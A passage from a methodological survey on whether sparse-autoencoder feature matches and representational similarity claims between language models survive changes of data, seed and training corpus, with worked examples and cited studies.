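Each dictionary has its own scale, so the slope doesn't have to be 1, but you need to know it to convert between the scales. A claim such as "model B's deception feature is more active than model A's on these conversations" therefore needs scalar invariance. Without it, B's feature may appear more active only because it has a lower threshold on that kind of text.

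A feature can change partners on a new dataset without the match really failing, because dictionaries often split one concept over several features. In the shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained, for instance, "United" has two features. A switch between two such near-duplicates matters little, but a switch matters much more if the feature's correlation with its old partner also drops sharply.

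Some features hardly fire on a given dataset, which makes their correlation meaningless or undefined. Ognev and colleagues measured a related problem by counting how many of their four models used each feature of the shared dictionary on at least 0.1% of tokens, first with 20,000 tokens and then with 100,000. Of the features that all four models used in the small sample, 92% were still used by all four in the larger one. Of those that seemed specific to one model, only 22% stayed specific, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% fell below the threshold in every model. So even with more text of the same kind, claims that only one model has a feature are much less reliable than claims that all the models have it.

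### A pair that matches on web text but not on code

Let feature A, in one model, fire on full stops that end a sentence, and let feature B, in the other, fire on full stops of any kind. To keep the arithmetic simple, count only whether each feature fires. Among $N$ tokens, A fires on $n_A$, B on $n_B$ and both on $n_{AB}$, and the correlation is

$$r=\frac{N\,n_{AB}-n_A\,n_B}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}$$

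In 10,000 tokens of web text, nearly every full stop ends a sentence. Both features fire on 90 tokens, and each fires alone on another 10 because neither is perfectly accurate, so their correlation is 0.90.

In 10,000 tokens of code, sentences appear only in comments, but programmers also use full stops to join names, as in "model.layer". A and B again fire together on 90 tokens and A fires alone on 10, but B now fires alone on 910, so the correlation falls to 0.27.

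| Text | Both fire | A alone | B alone | Correlation | B fires when A does | B fires when A doesn't | A fires when B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Code | 90 | 10 | 910 | 0.27 | 90% | 9.2% | 9% |
| Web text with few full stops | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.65 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |

For on/off features, the offset is how often B fires when A doesn't, and the slope is how much more often B fires when A does. From web text to code, the offset grows about ninetyfold, from 0.001 to 0.092, while the slope only drops from 0.90 to 0.81. Scalar invariance therefore clearly fails, while metric invariance roughly holds. But if you predict A from B instead, the slope drops from 0.90 to 0.09, because B usually fires where A does in both kinds of text, but A usually fires where B does only in web text.

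Whether configural invariance fails depends on the other features in B's dictionary. If one of them has a correlation of 0.4 with A on both datasets, A matches B on web text but matches that other feature on code, even though both models and both dictionaries are unchanged.

In the last row, the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.65 even though the relationship between the features hasn't changed. A fires only a tenth as often, but B responds to it with the same slope and offset as before. The correlation falls because the few times B fires without A now make up half of B's activity. A researcher who keeps only pairs above 0.7 would keep this pair on one dataset and discard it on the other.

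### The check by Lan and colleagues

After pairing features by their activations, Lan and colleagues ask whether the paired features also have similar weights. They build one matrix whose rows are the directions of the first dictionary's features, and another whose rows are the directions of the paired features, in the same order. They compare the two matrices with RSA and with SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that first discards the directions with little variance. In effect, SVCCA measures how well a linear map could turn one set of directions into the other, and RSA measures whether features that are close together in one dictionary are also close together in the other.

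For layer 11 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. This is good evidence that features that fire together in the two models also have related positions in their dictionaries. The low RSA score suggests that the distances between features match much less well.

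These scores cover only the pairs that remain after filtering. Lan and colleagues remove pairs with punctuation or no shared keyword among their five most activating examples. They also drop cases where several features have the same partner, and usually pairs with a correlation below 0.1. In most comparisons, about 20% of the pairs remain. Between layer 3 of the smaller Pythia and layer 5 of the larger one, 4,796 of 32,768 features remain.

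The filters change the results substantially. In one Pythia comparison, removing shared partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. Between two dictionaries for one small model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, whereas removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the improvement doesn't come just from having fewer pairs. The proposed explanation is that two features that fire on an exclamation mark may be tracking different words before it, such as a name in one model and food in the other, and correlation then pairs them even though they are unrelated.

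In their 2025 revision, Lan and colleagues added a test in which they matched the dictionaries of the two Pythia models separately on 40,000 tokens of RedPajama and 40,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the source of the web text in their main experiments. They plot SVCCA and RSA for every pair of layers and describe the two sets of results as similar, with OpenWebText slightly higher in most cases. They conclude that their method is "not highly dataset dependent" when it pairs features. A separate run with 90,000 tokens also gave similar results, except at one layer.

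This supports their general conclusions, such as that middle layers match best. It is much weaker evidence that individual features keep the same partners across corpora, because the test compares only summary scores. If each corpus leaves 5,000 pairs, the two sets could have few pairs in common and still produce the same SVCCA score. A direct test would measure how many features kept the same partner and how the slopes and offsets changed.

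Comparing features on two collections of mostly English web text is also a mild test. The two features in the full-stop example differ only on a kind of text that web pages rarely contain. Ognev and colleagues ran a similar check on their shared dictionary, which they had trained on educational web pages, and found that the agreement between models was essentially unchanged on Wikipedia. But Wikipedia is similar to the original text, and they had trained the dictionary to make the models agree.

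Code in the comparison data might raise agreement for some features and lower it for others. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares two kinds of dictionary for the same model, using 474 pairs of features that respond to the same token. The paired features' causal roles converged for 93% of the tokens from code and mathematics, but for only 29% of function words such as "the". Although the study compares dictionaries rather than models, its results suggest that a match rate depends heavily on which kinds of token are common in the comparison data.

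The filters also depend on the data. A feature's five most activating examples change with the corpus, so the filters can remove different features on different corpora. The list of excluded tokens covers the punctuation of ordinary prose, and Lan and colleagues note that they didn't filter out colons or brackets. On code, many features that respond to brackets could therefore pass a filter that removes the equivalent features on web text. That filter would remove the full-stop pair on web text before anyone could discover that the pair fails on code.

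### Choosing and scoring on the same tokens

If researchers pick a feature's best match from 30,000 candidates and report the correlation on the tokens they used to pick it, that correlation will be too high. *BRIDGE* (2026) explains the general problem for choosing between machine-learning models. The score of a single model fixed in advance is unbiased, but the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

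*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that, for ordinary classifiers, choosing the best of 10 set-ups by their test scores raised the average score by 0.040 compared with picking one at random, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose in 92% of datasets. Some of this gain probably reflects a better set-up, since the best of 10 tends to be better than a random one. But feature matching involves choosing from tens of thousands of candidates, so selection could inflate its scores more.

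The effect of luck depends on how often the features fire. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for their main Pythia results. Suppose a feature fires on 3 of those tokens, and the other dictionary has 32,768 unrelated features that each fire on 3 random tokens. Each unrelated feature has about a 9 in 30,000 chance of sharing a token with the first feature, so about 10 of them will. Those 10 each have a correlation of 0.33 with the first feature, and one of them becomes its partner, even though their expected correlation on new text is zero.

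If all the features fire on 30 tokens instead, the best chance match shares about 2 of those tokens, which gives a correlation of 0.07. A cutoff of 0.1 would remove that match but keep the one at 0.33. Requiring a minimum number of firings helps more than a cutoff. Ognev and colleagues require at least 10 firings in 100,000 tokens, which limits the correlation of a chance match between features that rare to about 0.10.

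The paper reports a median best-match correlation of 0.45 between dictionaries for different models, well above the level expected by chance. It calls this figure an upper bound on what any one-to-one matching could reach, because several features can share a partner. Differences between the models don't fully explain the gap below 1, since two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random seeds reached only 0.77. The median matched pair of features from different models shared 15 of their 50 most activating tokens. Researchers often label features based on these tokens, so a label for one feature may describe its partner poorly.

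Chance matches are more likely in real text than these calculations suggest, because tokens from the same document aren't independent. The 30,000 tokens for Pythia came from 100 passages. If one passage is about a French football club and no other mentions France or football, a feature for France and a feature for football will tend to fire in the same passage and could be mistaken for a match. Using text from more documents would help, but adding tokens from the same passage wouldn't.

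The usual remedy is to match features on one set of text and measure their correlation on another. *BRIDGE* describes a version of this called cross-fitting. The two sets should contain different documents. If researchers split the tokens of each document at random, the French football club would appear in both halves, and the false match would go undetected.

The main scores that Lan and colleagues report are less exposed to this bias than the correlations. They choose partners by activations but compute SVCCA and RSA from weights, so a chance match adds an unrelated pair of directions and would normally lower the score. Small groups of features are a separate problem because random pairing can give them higher scores. For 24 features related to emotions, random pairing gave an SVCCA of 0.15, compared with 0.05 for 228 features related to time. The random baseline accounts for this. In the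 Gemma models, 21 features for countries had an SVCCA of 0.39, which wasn't significantly above the random level of 0.17.

### When the meaning of a feature depends on the text

A matched pair can also mislead because neither feature's label is accurate. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for single neurons before dictionaries were in common use. The study looked at the ten sentences from each of four collections that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking out documents or other objects.

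A neuron's top sentences usually shared a clear pattern within one collection, but the pattern often changed between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four. Annotators agreed on a pattern in more than 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. Random directions in the activation space gave about the same results as neurons.

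The researchers' main explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of the model's activation space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region are close together and so have something in common, but those furthest along it in another region may share something else. Some directions, however, keep a meaning across all four collections. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection and for 1.9% in all four, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

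Dictionary training aims to find directions with a single meaning, so dictionary features may do better than BERT's neurons. But a feature's label and its match with a feature in another model are separate claims, and one can fail without the other. If another model had a counterpart to neuron 221 that also responded to songs on Quora and to dates on Wikipedia, the pair would be configurally invariant and only the label "song meanings" would be wrong. In the full-stop example, the pair fails even though the label "ends a sentence" fits A on both kinds of text.

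Dictionary features also have problems with new kinds of text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question from the information it has. They chose the best features using 2,000 SQuAD examples, fitted a slope and an intercept to turn each feature into a classifier, and tested the classifiers on four other datasets.

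*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that the best features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, compared with 90% for a linear classifier trained on the full activations. On other datasets, the features' results ranged from almost random to better than the linear classifier. In the later of the two layers studied, several features did well on equations with a missing variable, a few did well on short news-like passages, and performance on yes/no questions was poor. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference, so the features handled rewording better than a new kind of question.

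When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found features with over 80% accuracy on every one. In the earlier layer, however, the best features for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities were different from those they had chosen on SQuAD. The dictionary seems to contain several features that each indicate answerability in some settings, and the choice of data determines which one a researcher calls "the answerability feature". If two groups use different data to search for it in two models, they could match features that indicate answerability in different settings, or conclude that one model lacks it.

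The test also keeps the slope and intercept fitted on SQuAD, so a failure of scalar invariance would look the same as a loss of meaning. Refitting only the intercept on the new data would distinguish the two.

Features with identical directions can still be active on different tokens. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base language models and applied them to the models' chat versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. A base model and its chat version largely share an activation space, so one dictionary works for both and their features don't need to be matched. On the 13% to 17% of web-text tokens where the two models' representations differed most, the sets of active features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features on a token, about 18 to 67 of them are shared.

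Those tokens are the most extreme, so typical overlap is presumably higher. The kind of text also affected how well the dictionaries worked. Moving from web text to conversations increased unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

The largest difference appeared on harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless instructions in Gemma-2-2B, and another 64 in its chat version. Only 5 features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features made it comply with most harmful requests, while removing one built from the base model's features had much less effect. Only the chat model received its instructions in a chat format, which may explain part of the difference. But comparing these features on ordinary web text would probably not show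 the difference, because web pages contain few such instructions.

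## How the data used to train a dictionary changes its features

The comparisons above kept each dictionary fixed and changed only the text. Training a dictionary on a different corpus changes the list of features itself, so two researchers who study the same model can disagree about which features it has.

Researchers have to judge any effect of the corpus against a baseline, because two dictionaries trained on the same text still differ if they start from different random weights. A number called the random seed sets those weights.

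### One-to-one matching by direction

Researchers can pair the features of two dictionaries for the same layer of one model by direction alone. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the closest direction in the other dictionary, but several features can then end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this. It gives every feature $i$ a different partner $\pi(i)$ and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity:

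$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i \cos\big(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

where $d_i$ is a direction in the first dictionary and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner's direction in the second. Suppose each dictionary has two features, with these cosine similarities.

| | Feature P | Feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

A and B are both closest to P. Pairing A with P and B with Q gives a total of 1.20, while pairing A with Q and B with P gives 1.65. The algorithm picks the second option, even though A is closer to P than to Q.

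Each feature has a decoder direction, which is its column of $W'$, and an encoder direction, which is its row of $W$ and determines when the feature fires. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) runs the algorithm once for each direction and counts a feature as shared if both runs pair it with the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Chance matches rarely come near that threshold. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a feature's closest match among 12,288 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.14.

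The choice of pairing rule matters less in practice than the small example suggests. When Paulo and Belrose paired each feature with the closest direction instead of using the Hungarian algorithm, the fraction of shared features hardly changed.

### The effect of the random seed

Two dictionaries that differed only in their seed shared 42% of their features when each had 32,768 features for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% when each had 131,072 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B.

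Some of the remaining features are interpretable. One Pythia feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. The feature assigned to it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Training more dictionaries recovers such features only slowly. With nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

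The overlap also depends on how researchers train the dictionaries. It fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary larger or let more features fire on each input, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries that penalize large activations (an L1 penalty) overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features (TopK). So 30% is not a universal baseline, and a test of the corpus's effect should use dictionaries of the same type, size and training length.

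Sharing a seed can also make matches look too good. *Mechanistic Permutability*, which matched features between layers of one model, used a published collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2. The collection's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in it had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the paper's positive results probably depend on that shared seed.

### Different corpora for one model

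*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching and a Hypothesis on Position Features* (Cho, 2025) compared the two effects using GPT-2 small. All the dictionaries in the table have 12,288 features. TinyStories contains synthetic children's stories, OpenWebText contains web pages, and RedPajama and the Pile are large mixtures of text.

| What differed | Features matched |
|---|---|
| Corpus: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
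| Corpus: TinyStories or the Pile | 11% |
| Corpus: TinyStories or OpenWebText | 15% |
| Corpus: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Corpus: the Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Seed only, on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, on TinyStories | 56% |

Even dictionaries trained on the two most similar corpora overlapped only about half as much as dictionaries trained on the same corpus from different seeds. The Pile and RedPajama dictionaries also started from the same seed, which should have made them more alike, so the table may understate the effect of the corpus.

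This informal study covers one small model, and it compares corpora at a single layer with only one pair of seeds per corpus. Cho counted a feature as matched if its similarity to the closest decoder direction in the other dictionary passed a fixed threshold. Several features could share the same match, which Cho notes may overstate the similarity. The 55% figure is therefore not comparable with the 30% for Llama, which came from a stricter rule, a larger model and a dictionary over ten times the size. Other settings mattered too. On TinyStories, changing the number of active features per token from 16 to 64 left only 33% of features matched, which is close to the effect of swapping the Pile for RedPajama.

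If the outside corpus is the problem, one solution is to train dictionaries on the model's own text. In the later paper *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this using text the model generated from an empty prompt. They hoped to find the features the model actually uses, rather than patterns in somebody else's data. They then measured how many features two dictionaries trained from different seeds shared, using one-to-one matching and a threshold of 0.7.

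For Pythia 2.8B, dictionaries trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their features, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers, a kind of text this model had not been trained to handle. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text led to clearly more shared features than only one of the three collections. Ordinary web text did at least as well as the model's own text. In all five models tested, dictionaries trained from two seeds shared more features when trained on the Pile than on the model's own text, though for Gemma 2B the difference was negligible.

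Self-generated text is also a narrow sample in some ways. The first tokens of the passages Gemma 2B generated covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. These experiments compare dictionaries trained on the same corpus with different seeds, so they don't show whether a dictionary trained on the model's own text would match one trained on the Pile.

### A direction that web text misses

Changing the training corpus can remove an important feature from a dictionary. The refusal direction is the difference between a chat model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. In a 2024 experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, researchers trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features with identical settings, one on the Pile and one on a million chatbot conversations. They then tried to reconstruct the refusal direction from a few features of each dictionary.

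A single feature from the chat dictionary did better than 32 features from the web dictionary. The chat dictionary's most relevant feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest feature in the web dictionary seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, often firing on words such as "bomb".

This is probably because a dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, and training favors the ones that reduce the total error most. Suppose there is room for one more feature. A refusal feature would reduce the error by 10 units each time it fires, and a feature for chemical formulas would reduce it by 1 unit.

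| Training text | Refusal feature fires | Error saved per million tokens | Formula feature fires | Error saved per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | once per million tokens | 10 | 100 times | 100 |
| Chat | 1,000 times | 10,000 | 100 times | 100 |

Training on web text picks the formula feature and training on chat picks the refusal feature, although the model represents both throughout.

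The experiment also included dictionaries trained on the base version of Qwen. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations over chat text captured the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's own activations over web text. So for this direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. Someone comparing a base model's web dictionary with a chat model's chat dictionary could easily conclude that chat training had created a feature, when much of the difference came from the text. The model was very small, though, and there was only one dictionary for each combination of model and text, so some of the gap could be due to the random seed.

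### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Even with low overlap between seeds, two dictionaries can cover the same part of activation space and divide it up differently. Suppose one dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No cosine between a feature in one and a feature in the other exceeds 0.67, so none count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

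In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. For each feature, they measured how often a close match appeared in the other 95 dictionaries. About 52% of features, which they call stable, reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. About 10%, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

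Deleting stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable group was larger to allow for how rarely its features fire. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable features were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they spanned were nearly the same in every run. To check whether this instability could arise without noise in the features themselves, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions can make them unstable but, as they acknowledge,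 not that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

Their method also reveals a problem that feature descriptions do not. Dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, still produced features with convincing descriptions, but few of those features reappeared across seeds.

Stable features do not always carry most of the signal. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In five models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

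Delisle and Tan trace this mismatch between seeds to a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variance along one direction. In the five affected models, that direction holds at least 93% of the total variance. A TopK dictionary can reconstruct it from many different combinations of features, so dictionaries trained with different seeds use different combinations. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in these models. The share across the whole dictionary stayed at 44–68%. The same kind of direction would also dominate linear CKA.

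These results conflict less than they seem to, because the features that rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all features, importance still had a weak positive correlation with reproducibility. But researchers often study only the top-ranked features, where the problem is worst.

Comparisons between corpora remain in doubt. Gerasimov and colleagues changed only the seed, and a subspace that reappears when the text is the same may not reappear when the text changes. In the Qwen experiment, the web dictionary rebuilt the refusal direction less accurately even when it used all its features, so it had lost some of the information rather than only dividing it differently among features.

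### When matched directions have different effects

Features with matching directions can be active on different inputs, so removing them can have different effects. Li (2026) tested this on two vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Each test compared the change in the model's output from removing a feature with the change from removing its one-to-one match in another seed's dictionary. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

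At the layer where the features act, Li's measure of mismatch has a simple form:

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' activations across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. A mismatch of at most 0.25 predicts a pass. For two equally strong features with $\rho = 1$, a $c$ of 0.7 gives a mismatch of 0.6, which fails. If $c$ is 0.95 but $\rho$ is 0.8, the mismatch is 0.48, which also fails. Meeting the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is therefore reasonable evidence that two features are related, but weak evidence that they are interchangeable.

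### Does more training data help?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on activations from samples of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same and counted shared features using Paulo and Belrose's rule. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

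| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that chooses the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs. More features match as the amount of training data grows, but most still don't match at 50 million tokens. By then, the dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations almost as well as the reference does, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features.

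More features match under a looser criterion, which requires only that a feature's two directions give it the same partner in the reference. BatchTopK features met this criterion 67% of the time even at 5 million tokens. But partners can have little in common. For example, one feature for medical topics such as cancer had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The figures may also be higher than they would be if the dictionaries had been trained from different random seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. Each dictionary has at least 16,384 features, so such matches would be very unlikely unless both dictionaries had started from the same random weights.

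They also prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the data grow. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the best possible dictionary and that only one best dictionary exists, apart from the order of its features. If the two sets of directions in the three-dimensional example fit the activations equally well, no amount of data will favour one over the other.

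Real dictionaries behave much as this suggests. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%. More text of the same kind also helps little with concepts that rarely appear in it, so the Qwen researchers changed the text instead.

### Features that only one model seems to have

All this makes it risky to say that one model has a feature and another lacks it. If you compared Llama 3 8B with itself, using two dictionaries trained from different seeds, 70% of the features in the first would seem to be missing from the second. Training the dictionaries on different corpora would probably increase that share.

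Training several dictionaries per model reduces the risk of missing a feature, but by much less for features that rarely reappear across seeds. A feature that reappears in 75% of runs has a 1.6% chance of being absent from three independent runs, while one that reappears in 5% of runs has an 86% chance. Absence from several dictionaries is therefore good evidence that a model lacks a feature only if that feature usually reappears across seeds.

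A crosscoder trains one dictionary on two models at once, so features don't need to be matched afterward. Each feature has a single activation for a given input but two decoder directions, one per model. If a feature's direction in model B has almost zero length, the feature contributes almost nothing to B's reconstruction, and researchers label it specific to model A.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these labels were wrong for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder's L1 penalty grows with the length of both directions. Suppose a feature always fires with strength 1, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length. The best length in each model is then the feature's true strength in that model minus 0.2, or zero if that is negative. A feature with a true strength of 1 in the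 chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0, so it looks exclusive to the chat model.

The crosscoder can also describe one concept with different features in the two models. To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues find the number $\beta$ by which to multiply the chat direction to best fit each model's activations. They then divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example, the ratio is 0.2, which shows that the base model has a weaker copy of the feature. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only features had one of these problems, while BatchTopK largely avoided them.

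Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different architectures. They reserve part of the dictionary for each model, because ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. But the crosscoder will fill the reserved space even if the models have few real differences. In a test on artificial data, their version found more of the exclusive features but generally also mislabelled more features as exclusive.

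They therefore check exclusivity separately. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a feature's direction, and ask another language model whether adding the direction changes both models' answers in the same way. This check is useful because it bypasses the dictionary, but it still depends on data. A map fitted on text that rarely mentions Chinese politics could translate a feature for that topic badly even if both models had it.

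Both crosscoder studies used training data that mixed web text and chat, and the mixture determines which differences a crosscoder can find. The chat-only features that Minder and colleagues describe include several related to refusal and to the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A crosscoder trained only on web pages would be unlikely to learn either kind.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after training on a narrow task. The mixture used to train the crosscoder normally includes some of that task's data, but the researchers left it out in two cases. In one, training on narrowly harmful examples had made the models misbehave more broadly. In the other, a model had been trained on false reports that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban. The crosscoder still found the same kinds of features for the new behaviour.

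This is encouraging, but the test was mild. Kassem and colleagues judged the features by their general behaviour and did not count how many stayed the same. The mixture still included answers written by the retrained model, which probably contained traces of what it had learned. They also did not vary the balance of web text and chat, which could matter more, judging by the Qwen experiment.

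## How to test whether a similarity claim survives new data

Most of the checks described so far changed the data only once, usually to a similar source. For a more convincing test, researchers can decide in advance which inputs the claim covers, sample several datasets from those inputs, and then work through the three levels in order.

### Stating the claim and sampling the inputs

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two possible titles for the same brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", while in the second it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would choose the second, but the usual statistics support only the first, because they treat the participants as a random sample and the words as fixed.

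Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. If a few of the chosen nouns happen to be vivid, every participant responds strongly to them, and adding participants makes the false difference more statistically significant. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases, which would turn an intended 5% into at least 50%.

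Westfall and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen brain-imaging experiments and found that 63 clearly needed conclusions that generalize to new stimuli. They reanalysed several datasets with a model that includes a separate effect for each stimulus, and found that the usual test statistics were 50% to 200% too high in most of them. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, using this model reduced the standardized effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

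A comparison of AI models on thousands of passages may still generalize poorly if the passages come from only three corpora. Suppose model A is closer to B than to C by an average of 0.05 across the three. Sampling passages adds an error of 0.01 to the gap on each corpus, and the true gap varies between corpora with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the claim covers only these three corpora, the standard error of the average gap is 0.006, so the gap is nearly nine standard errors. If the corpora are instead treated as a sample of text in general, the standard error is 0.058 and the gap is less than one standard error. Adding corpora would reduce this larger standard error, but adding passages from the same three would barely change it.

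Yarkoni makes the argument more general in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). A verbal claim and the statistics behind it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, but psychologists often treat only people as a random sample when they also want to generalize over stimuli, tasks and research sites. The claim that two models have similar representations has the same problem if it is based on one sample of Wikipedia. A researcher can either test the models on a wider range of data or limit the claim to text like that sample.

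A test doesn't need to generalize to new conditions when the data already include every condition of interest. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study of how the brain represents finger movements. The study included all five fingers, so the researchers could treat them as fixed.

A similarity claim should name its inputs, as in "On English requests to a chatbot, a linear map carries model A's refusal direction into model B." The researcher can then list the kinds of request the claim covers, such as coding help, medical questions and role play, and draw several sources at random from that list instead of using whichever datasets are at hand.

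It is also best to fix the layers now, because if you choose a new best layer for each dataset, the score can stay high even though the correspondence has moved to another layer. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* reports that the network layers that best predicted neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex, often differed between natural and synthetic images.

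### Testing a correspondence level by level

For all three levels, split each dataset into one set of documents for fitting and another for testing.

You can test configural invariance with dictionary features by matching them separately on each dataset and counting how many keep the same partner. Matching is noisy, so you need a baseline from matching separately on two halves of one dataset. If 85% of features keep their partner between two halves of web text, and 60% do so between web text and code, the change of text accounts for about 25 of the 40 percentage points lost. Features that rarely fire on code should count as untested.

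Whole layers have no pairs to follow, so a researcher can instead find the directions in each model that carry most of the covariance between the two models on the first dataset. They can then measure how much of the covariance on the second dataset lies along those directions, compared with how much lies along the best directions for that dataset.

The transfer test described earlier covers the other two levels. Suppose you fit a map on Wikipedia and test it on legal contracts, where the neuron activation you want to predict in model B has a variance of 4.

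| Map used on the contracts | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes and offset refitted on contracts | 0.80 | 80% |
| Slopes from Wikipedia, offset refitted | 0.96 | 76% |
| Slopes and offset from Wikipedia | 3.21 | 20% |

Using the Wikipedia slopes costs only 4 percentage points, so metric invariance roughly holds. Using the Wikipedia offset as well costs another 56, so scalar invariance fails. The last two errors differ by exactly the square of the average prediction error, which is 1.5 here:

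$$3.21=0.96+1.5^2$$

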